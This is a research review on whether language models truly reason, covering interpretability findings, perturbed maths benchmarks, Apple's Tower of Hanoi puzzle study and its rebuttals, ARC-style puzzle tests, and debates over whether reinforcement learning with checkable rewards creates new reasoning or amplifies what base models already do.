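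For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For mathematics problems, the influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the results of the intermediate steps. The same documents tended to influence answers to many problems of the same kind, and they often demonstrated a procedure, for example by working through a formula or giving code for it.

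Both sides of the dispute can cite this result. It is evidence against the view that models look up stored solutions, because a document about calculating slopes helps a model calculate slopes that the document never mentions. But it also shows that the training data included demonstrations of the procedure. That fits the position of Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues, who say that models extend patterns in their training data, and it counts against calling the ability untrained in the strong sense.

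A student who learns to calculate slopes from a textbook also depends on a demonstration, but teachers would still say the student reasons through the next problem. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that models invent methods than against the claim that they reason. Its main weakness is that it covers only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of such models' training data, and the rest could contain solutions to particular problems.

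### Can anyone trace a reasoning model?

A long chain of thought is much harder to trace than a single answer because every token has its own graph. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes circuit tracing as still labour-intensive and limited to individual examples. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) therefore traces only selected tokens and combines them into a small graph for each sentence.

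*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) examines whole chains of thought in four reasoning models. It estimates how much the probability of each step depends on earlier steps, partly by leaving steps out. The first and last steps had special influence, and in the middle and later parts of their solutions, the models seemed to refer back to the question. Because the method treats each written step as a unit and does not examine circuits, it reveals links between steps but not how the network gets from one to the next.

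The circuit evidence comes mostly from short answers, and the limits it shows do not carry over directly to reasoning models. A model that writes down an intermediate answer, such as "Texas", can read it back and start again from its first layer. *Physics of Language Models* argues that unwritten steps still matter, because a model that can take two such steps for each written one could reason twice as deeply in a text of the same length.

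### Which of these findings count as reasoning?

In the loosest sense, reasoning means getting the right answer to a problem with several steps, so answering the Dallas question and doing the sums both count. Choosing the rhyme involves planning towards a goal, but calling that reasoning stretches the word.

The stricter sense of reasoning requires steps that follow from one another and an answer that depends on them. The Dallas question is the clearest case. If Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin, the conclusion follows, and the swap to California shows that the answer depends on the middle step. Claude's addition also qualifies when its estimate is close enough, because only one number near 92 ends in 5. The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe fit less well, because they add up partial support for many answers and no single step has to be right.

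None of the circuits meets the strictest standard, which is a procedure that works for every instance of a problem. Two-step recall can fail even when the model knows the facts involved, and the addition circuit works only for short numbers. Ruis and colleagues' result suggests that models reuse a procedure across problems with different numbers, but influence functions cannot show how wide a range of problems that procedure covers.

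## Do models fail when a familiar problem is changed or made longer?

Researchers can test whether a model uses a general procedure, without looking inside it, by changing the names or numbers in a familiar problem. The steps stay the same, so a model that works the problem out should still get it right, while one that relies on having seen it before should do worse. Højer's ε similarly measures how far a model's predictions shift when only the surface of a text changes.

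Making a problem longer is a less direct test than changing it, because a model that follows a correct procedure can still make more mistakes when there are more steps, as people do in long sums. Lower accuracy on longer problems is therefore evidence that the model isn't following such a procedure only if accuracy falls faster than a fixed error rate per step would predict, or if the errors occur where a shortcut would fail.

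### New names, new numbers and small kiwis

GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, came out in 2021, so later models may have trained on its test questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of those questions into templates and had a program fill in new names and numbers, making 50 new versions of each question. They tested 25 models on these versions, with eight worked examples in every prompt.

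They also changed more than the names and numbers in the questions. Some versions added conditions, such as another price band and a discount for large bills in a question about the price of a phone call. Other versions included a remark that sounds relevant but isn't. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

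These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 81 | 38 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 88 | 63 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 95 | 89 | 66 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 93 | 94 | 77 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that LLMs cannot reason logically and instead try to reproduce solution steps from their training data. Changing the names and numbers in a problem is the most direct test of this claim, but it produced the weakest evidence for it. GPT-4o's score did not change. Most of the smaller models did worse, but the significance test for those drops treated the score on the original questions as exact. That score came from only 100 questions. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov proposed a test that allows for error in both scores. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept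 that their results are not statistically significant under that test.

They also found it striking that scores varied so much between versions. For one small model, Phi-3.5-mini, the best and worst of the 50 sets were about 15 points apart. But this model got 82 per cent of questions right, and if its errors are independent, its scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of about 3.8 points (√(0.82 × 0.18 / 100)). The best and worst of 50 such sets would typically be about 17 points apart by chance, so the spread is not evidence of anything beyond the model's average error rate.

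Small models' accuracy dropped sharply as conditions were added, and each one lowered it by more than the last. A fixed chance of error per step would not produce that pattern. But an added condition can require more than one step, and a discount that applies only above a certain total is probably harder than another price band.

Adding irrelevant remarks, however, lowered scores by 32 points for GPT-4o and 15 for o1-preview, which is far too much to be chance. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question, without the remark, helped some a lot and others hardly at all. What the errors mean is still debatable, because school problems rarely contain pointless facts and a pupil might also assume that the small kiwis matter. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the models unfavourably with a schoolchild who understands mathematics, but they reported no results from schoolchildren.

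Their evidence supports a narrower claim than the one they made. An irrelevant remark could mislead every model they tested, up to o1-preview in September 2024, but it misled the stronger models less often. o1-preview also lost no accuracy when problems had extra conditions. A June 2025 essay, *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, described LLMs as becoming harder to trick over time, but gave no figures for this test.

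### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, several of the same Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a more ambitious test of reasoning models. They used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules.

The best known is the **Tower of Hanoi**, which has three pegs and a stack of discs on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A simple method works for any number of discs. The solver alternates between moving the smallest disc to the next peg, always in the same direction round the three pegs, and making the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc where it is. Solving the puzzle with *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves.

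In **River Crossing**, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In **Checker Jumping**, red and blue counters swap ends of a line by sliding and jumping. **Blocks World** involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They ran 25 attempts at each size, let the models write up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator.

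On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored close to zero. All the reasoning models eventually failed this way, including OpenAI's o3-mini in a further test, though on larger puzzles than the ordinary models did. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought, but near the point of collapse they began to write shorter ones, although they had plenty of tokens left.

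Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out. The collapse still came at about the same puzzle size. The same thing happened with Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar. They concluded that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

### Impossible crossings and long answers

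Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. The most damaging point was that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. With a boat that holds three, at most five pairs can cross, but the tests included puzzles with more pairs and counted all attempts at those larger puzzles as failures. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases when they revised their paper. They said the main finding stood because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings.

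Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room to write their answers. The table below uses the reply's estimate of 10 tokens per move. The last two columns show the chance of a perfect solution if a solver gets each move right 99 or 99.9 per cent of the time.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Perfect at 99% per move | Perfect at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
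| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Almost 0 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The full solution to a 15-disc Tower of Hanoi doesn't fit in 64,000 tokens, so failures at that size don't show whether a model can reason. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 discs for this reason. But most models' accuracy collapsed before nine discs, at sizes where the solution would have fitted many times over.

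The first version of the reply put the limit at about seven discs, close to where the models failed. It assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves again at every step. After readers objected that models don't do this, Lawsen corrected the limit to 12 or 13 discs and changed the argument. The revised reply argues that the models choose to stop early because they expect the answer to be too long.

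*Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* provides some evidence for that from a partial repeat of the experiment. With nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then gave a wrong list of moves without working it out. This is a simple explanation for the shorter chains of thought on large puzzles, but it does not explain the failures at seven and eight discs.

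Ordinary slips don't fully explain those failures either. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight discs the first illegal move typically came at around move 40. If a model slipped equally often at every move, its error rate would be roughly 2.5 per cent, and it would solve only about 46 per cent of five-disc puzzles, which take 31 moves (0.975³¹). Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. It also went wrong before move 50 with 12 discs but got past move 100 with 10. The models seem to have become less reliable at each move as the puzzle grew, although the method stayed the same. This is better evidence than the collapse itself that they weren't following a general procedure.

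### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 discs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and others nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen acknowledges that there were too few trials for firm statistics. The program is a textbook exercise, so the models may have memorized it. Still, the result shows that they could already produce the method, which would explain why supplying it in the prompt made no difference. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models had trouble carrying out the method.

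Whether that is a failure of reasoning depends on what one wants to know. Shojaee and colleagues compare a model that uses a program to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, where the examiner already has the answer and is testing the student. The essay *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* disagrees. Its author expects to fail at writing out 1,023 moves by hand and considers it intelligent to write a script instead.

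The strictest definition of reasoning requires a procedure that works at any length. By that definition, the exam comparison is the right one, and the models of early 2025 failed. But people might fail too. A VentureBeat reporter asked the Apple researchers why they had not tested people on the same puzzles, and had received no reply when the article was published. Without that test, the results show that the models have a limit, but not whether people share it.

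Lawsen had written most of the reply with Claude Opus, and Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes a later post in which Lawsen says it was meant as "obvious satire". Gary Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, called the reply an error-ridden joke and said the Apple paper was still basically correct. The reply's token arithmetic was wrong at first, but its point that six pairs cannot cross in a boat for three is correct even if the reply was meant as satire.

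Marcus sees the collapse as another case of neural networks failing on problems unlike their training data, a weakness he has described since 1998. This is a plausible explanation of the Tower of Hanoi results, since examples with three or four discs are common and examples with ten are not. The broader claim that LLMs only solve problems others have already solved has not held up. Quanta Magazine reports that an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026.

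### Does the collapse survive a fairer test?

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To rule out the length of the answer as a cause of failure, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time and started each new request from the position the last one had reached. They ran ten trials at each size. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and struggled from four discs. The pair rarely made illegal moves but often went back and forth without making progress.

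Results on River Crossing were very different once all the puzzles had solutions. With a boat for four, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, the setting in which the models Apple tested had collapsed with three pairs. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three.

The result with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because one pair can stay in the boat and take the others across, one pair at a time, without breaking a rule. That takes 99 trips over and 98 back. The model therefore repeated a simple pattern for nearly 200 moves, which shows that length alone does not cause a collapse. With five pairs and a boat for three, few moves are safe, so the solver has to search for them.

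Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, removed another possible cause of failure by using software to track the discs and block illegal moves. After each move, the software showed the model the new position and everything it had done so far. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 did worse this way than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They got stuck in loops, and when they returned to a position with eight discs, they repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40 per cent of the time.

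Su and colleagues conclude that apparent reasoning is largely following the most probable pattern. Their evidence is weak for such a broad claim. They ran each test only once, and the models that used the software were the ordinary versions, not the reasoning models the Apple paper was about. They also acknowledge that writing the whole solution at once may be easier for a model that has memorised it.

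So the claim of a collapse was wrong for large River Crossing puzzles but has held up for the Tower of Hanoi, at least in models from 2025. In July 2026 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that a quirk in the training of outdated models had caused Apple's results. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem and that the tests would be worth repeating.

Bubeck gave no figures and did not say what the quirk was. The re-tests by Dellibarda Varela, Su and their colleagues used older models, so they cannot confirm or refute Bubeck's statement. If Bubeck is right, a current model without tools should be about as accurate per move with ten discs as with five. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, gave the same magazine a more sceptical explanation. In his view, Apple found the limit of how many steps the models' training had prepared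 them for, and newer models have pushed that limit further, mostly without learning the underlying algorithm. Both explanations predict better scores from newer models, so only tests well beyond the new limit could distinguish between them.

### Chains of thought in an artificial world

Nobody outside the companies knows what the models in these tests trained on, so it is hard to tell how unfamiliar a puzzle is to them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) avoids this problem by training language models from scratch in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy, where the researchers control every example. They then change the task, length and format of the test problems.

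Suppose a model has learned to apply rule A and then rule B to a string of letters. A new task might require B and then A, a longer problem might require three rules in a row, and in a new format the question might be worded differently. In the study, chains of thought worked when problems resembled the training data and broke down as the problems became less similar to it. The study calls such reasoning "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

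This is sound evidence that a chain of thought can look like reasoning without being a general procedure. It is much weaker evidence about full-size LLMs because training on a narrow set of problems, as in Yadlowsky and colleagues' experiment with function families, does little to push a network towards a general method.

### Right grid, wrong rule

The tests described so far count errors. But a model can also get the right answer by using a rule that happens to fit, in which case its score overstates its ability. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute looked for such cases in puzzles modelled on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019.

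An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. At its high-effort setting, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88 per cent on one set of these puzzles, while people averaged 64 per cent on a somewhat easier set. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked whether such models find the rule the puzzle's designers intended.

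The study used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around 16 ideas such as "inside and outside". Models had to give the finished grid and state their rule in words. When the grids came as text, with a number for each colour, o3 got 77 per cent right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 66 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 60 per cent. People, who saw pictures, got 73 per cent. The human score counts only first attempts, which may be why it is lower than the 91 per cent that *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports for people on the same puzzles. GPT-4 scored 25 per cent in that 2023 paper.

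The researchers sorted the rules by hand into those that matched the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that were wrong. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the rarest values, sort them by number and return the second smallest. In a row whose colours are coded 2, 4, 8, this gives 4, which is also the middle colour. If the row were 8, 2, 4 instead, the middle colour would be 2, but the rule would still give 4. The codes are arbitrary labels, so a rule that depends on their numerical order is a shortcut.

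Beger and colleagues found that the best models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did. In a sample of answers they checked, the grid followed from the stated rule more than 90 per cent of the time, so the rules are a fair guide to how the models chose their answers. But the comparison with people is not quite even, because the text version included a misleading cue, the numbers, that people looking at coloured squares never saw. A rule that fits every example is also a valid inference, even if it is not the one a person would make.

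Counting only correct grids would have underrated the models' grasp of the ideas when the tasks were shown as pictures, though it would have overrated it in text. With pictures and no tools, none of the three models got more than 7 per cent of the grids right, and they often misjudged the size of the grid. Yet many of the rules they stated were the intended ones. Letting o3 run Python raised its score to 29 per cent.

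In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new puzzles to make shortcuts easier to detect. Each puzzle has ten test grids instead of the usual few, so a rule that works by luck on one grid is likely to fail on another. The best of the open-weight models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the grids right on average, but every model got all ten grids right on less than 24 per cent of the puzzles.

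If a model either had the rule for a puzzle or didn't, and always applied it without mistakes, it would solve all ten grids on 63 per cent of the puzzles. If its errors were independent and all puzzles were equally hard, it would do so on only about 1 per cent (0.63¹⁰). The actual result lies between the two. The model solved all ten grids on a good share of the puzzles, but only some of the grids on many others. Counting and ordering were the hardest ideas, with top scores of 33 and 40 per cent, and finding the centre was the easiest, at 83 per cent.

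Mondorf and colleagues also looked at the models' internal activations. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, produced similar activations even when their rules were quite different. This suggests that the models form some general ideas, though not the ones ConceptARC's designers used to group the puzzles. As with probes, similar activations do not prove that the models use these ideas to find their answers.

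### Games without instructions

A benchmark stays new to models only for a while. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original ARC benchmark, o3 scored 3 per cent in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues' paper *ARC-AGI-2*. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent. By then the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had moved on to one that was less like a set of puzzles.

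ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to experiment to work out the goal, then plan how to reach it. At launch, the foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every game and that the leading models scored under 1 per cent.

The foundation later studied 160 runs by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which also scored under 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes Opus 4.7 as settling early on a wrong theory of the game and acting on it, while GPT-5.5 came up with more ideas, including the right one in a game about mirror images, but kept dropping them for comparisons with Tetris, Frogger and the Tower of Hanoi.

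People also cling to wrong theories and get distracted by familiar ones, but they recovered, while these models almost never did. These errors have little to do with long answers or careless slips, so the explanations available for failures on the Tower of Hanoi do not apply here.

By November the gap had mostly closed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), quotes ARC Prize's verified results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which were 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the same month, gives 79 per cent on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

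The setup is the software that connects a model to the game. It determines what the model sees each turn, how much of the earlier play and its own notes the model keeps, and how it enters its moves. Adapting the setup doesn't change the model's weights, so the 30 points that GPT-6.2 Astra gained cannot come from further training. How much of that gain reflects the model's own ability depends on what the adapted setup does. If it only lets the model keep its earlier reasoning from one turn to the next, as a human player would, then the model already had an ability that it couldn't fully use in the standard setup. If it supplies a strategy for exploring the games, then part of the procedure is in the software, as it was when Gemini 2.5 Pro added long numbers by running a program.

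Even the standard scores refute the idea that models of this kind cannot handle unfamiliar games, but they do not show how the models became able to do so. Developers could train on similar games once the format was public, so a high score in November is weaker evidence that a model can handle something new than the same score would have been in March.

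## Does reinforcement learning create reasoning or bring out what was already there?

Rising scores on tests such as ARC-AGI-3 do not show whether training gave the models a new ability or made an existing one more reliable. Researchers have argued over this question about reasoning models since early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the details of how it trained one.

### Training on answers that a program can check

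In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, nobody has to write out a solution for the model to copy. One round of training has three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem. They differ because it picks each token partly at random.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training program adjusts the weights to make the successful answers more probable and the failed ones less probable.

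DeepSeek's version of the third step, called GRPO, gives each answer a score relative to the others:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

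A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time has a 28 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries. At a success rate of 0.01 per cent, that chance falls to 0.16 per cent. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a base model that already solves the problems occasionally. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied it to a range of base models, found that training fails unless the problems are of a difficulty that the base model can solve by exploring.

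### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero in this way from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The training rewarded only correct final answers and the use of markers to separate the reasoning from the answer. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

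DeepSeek-R1-Zero's chains of thought also grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Partway through an equation, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and began again. The model's use of the word "wait" rose suddenly around that time. DeepSeek presented this rechecking as a strategy the model had developed by itself, and it became the best-known example of reasoning that emerged without being taught.

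An appendix to the same paper weakens that reading. The base model's training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of written reasoning. It also included some web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek did not show the model how to check its work during reinforcement learning, but the earlier training text probably included many examples of people, and some of other models, doing so.

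Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 competition problems. The model's answers already included "Aha!", and on a question about Pascal's triangle it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gave a correct formula. In an earlier blog post, they had found such self-correction in smaller base models, including versions of Qwen, and noted that it did not necessarily lead to a right answer.

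R1-Zero corrected itself more often than its base model did. But for nearly half of the questions Liu and colleagues analysed, its answers with self-correction were no more accurate than its answers without it. Self-correction may still help, because a model may correct itself more often when an attempt is already going badly.

They also found that a flaw in GRPO may explain some of the growth in answer length. The method divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that one of 100 tokens gets. Training therefore favours long wrong answers over short ones. Among right answers, the flaw favours short ones, so it can't explain why R1-Zero's right answers were about eight times as long as its base model's.

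Reinforcement learning therefore did not create self-correction, at least in this model. Training did improve accuracy, though, and corrected most of the base model's wrong answers on Liu and colleagues' 500 problems.

### What a model can solve in *k* tries

If a base model already corrects itself, it may also already be able to solve the problems that the trained model solves, only less often. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others:

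pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k

Suppose a base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each problem in a test, and a tuned model always solves 60 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Tries (*k*) | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 16 | 28% | 60% |
| 64 | 73% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

The tuned model is the better choice for getting a single answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems if someone checks 256 attempts at each.

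Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models did better when each model had one try per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 tries.

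They also listed which of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME each of a smaller pair of models could solve. The base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning is "bounded by the base model", and that training makes good answers more frequent but loses some of the rarer ones.

Their most controlled comparison supports a more modest conclusion. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 2,000 olympiad-style problems and tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

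| Model | Olympiad-style, 1 try | Olympiad-style, 256 tries | MATH-500, 1 try | MATH-500, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| Reinforce++ (another algorithm) | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

With 256 tries per problem, the base model and the briefly trained models score about the same. On MATH-500, the models trained with each of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues tested score slightly higher than the base model. Only the model from the longer run scores clearly lower, by about 5 points on the olympiad-style problems. With 128 problems per step, that run went through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times, so the drop may come from too much training on too few problems.

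Yue and colleagues also showed that pass@k can detect an expansion in what a model can solve. A Qwen model fine-tuned on chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every *k*. They took this as evidence that a model can learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger teacher but not from its own rewarded attempts. But the teacher was trained with reinforcement learning from a much larger base model, so the experiment does not show where the teacher's reasoning came from.

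### Lucky guesses and longer training

With many tries, a model can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 64 per cent chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. To address this, Yue and colleagues removed the AIME questions whose answers a model could guess without working them out, and the pattern remained. They also read the base model's chains of thought for the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and judged that five out of six had at least one correct chain.

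One of the chains they print as correct shows how hard such judgements are. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The base model added the four groups of owners and got 1,924 instead of 2,024, then added 437 and 468 and got 805 instead of 905. Both sums are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when it subtracts one from the other, and it reaches the right answer, 73.

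Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted a try as successful only if its reasoning was also correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up as before when only the final answer counted, but under the stricter measure the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems up to 1,024 tries. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended.

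On two easier tests the difference was less clear, and on Minerva, which includes many physics problems, training brought no improvement. A language model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues had it check each chain several times and confirmed some of its verdicts by hand, but because it is a reasoning model itself, it may be biased towards the style of other reasoning models.

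They offer a proof of why rewarding right answers should improve reasoning. If correct chains of reasoning lead to right answers more often than flawed ones do, correct chains will get above-average rewards, and training will make them more common. This explains how training could amplify correct chains that a model already writes, but not how the model could come to write a kind it never wrote before, so the proof is compatible with much of what Yue and colleagues believe.

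Programming is a better test than mathematics because a program that passes all its tests is rarely a lucky guess. Yue and colleagues found that the curves crossed there too. In the sample of problems they list, the trained model solved 20 and its starting model solved 23, with 19 in common. The one problem that only the trained model solved is too little evidence to draw a conclusion from, but it means that "bounded" is not strictly accurate.

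Other teams argued that Yue and colleagues had studied models with too little training. NVIDIA says its ProRL method, which continues reinforcement learning for many more steps, could expand the range of problems a model can solve, although performance eventually levelled off. Wen and colleagues report that the ProRL team found new patterns of reasoning but acknowledged some loss on pass@k, and they also cite AceReason-Nemotron, a model whose developers reported statistically significant gains at up to 1,024 tries. So the crossing is common but not universal, and the evidence for it comes from particular training runs.

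### Can old skills add up to a new one?

Even if training only makes existing steps more reliable, it can enable a model to solve problems it almost never solved before. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million tries (0.5²⁰), so it would almost certainly fail all of 1,024 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95 per cent, the model will solve the problem 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰).

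No single step in this example is new, but pass@k would show a new ability at any number of tries researchers could practically run. The model could not learn this from the 20-step problem itself because all its sampled answers would be wrong. It could start with problems of two or three steps and then move on to longer ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems, can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

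There is some evidence of this from arithmetic. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, generated random multi-step calculations that no model could have seen before. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards, its performance rose above what they took to be the base model's ceiling. They had defined that ceiling on MATH-500 as success within 16 tries. If they used the same definition here, the ceiling is much easier to exceed than one based on the 256 or 1,024 tries in the other studies.

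A longer calculation is also a modest kind of novelty because it repeats familiar operations, whereas a new method of proof might combine ideas that never appeared together in training. Pass@k does not distinguish between the two. It records whether a model solved a problem but not the method used, which can be old or new whether or not the problem is familiar.

### Random rewards that raised scores

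In 2025 Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. The result seemed to cast doubt on the whole method. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, notes that Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and that Qwen's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME problems.

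Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had been trained on questions from the MATH-500 test. When they gave it only the first 60 per cent of each question, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8 per cent of the questions and answered 2.4 per cent correctly. Qwen completed none of the questions from a test published after its release. It had evidently been trained on many of the MATH-500 questions.

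On the random calculations, the model improved steadily only when the rewards were correct. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's arithmetic. Wu and colleagues concluded that random rewards had merely helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that such training switches the model from reasoning to recall.

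The contamination is well established, but it may not be the whole explanation. Long calculations differ from competition problems in ways other than being new, so a method could fail on them for other reasons. The prompt format also has a large effect. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6 per cent on MATH-500 with its standard chat format and 69.0 per cent when given only the question. This 18-point difference is nearly as large as the gain from random rewards, and it required no training. Almost any training might teach the model to cope with the format.

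*Checking the Checkers* describes two other proposals. One attributes the gains to clipping, a limit on how far each update can change the model, which may amplify habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. The other attributes them to the strength of the starting model, with gains outside the Qwen family as evidence. The review leaves the question open.

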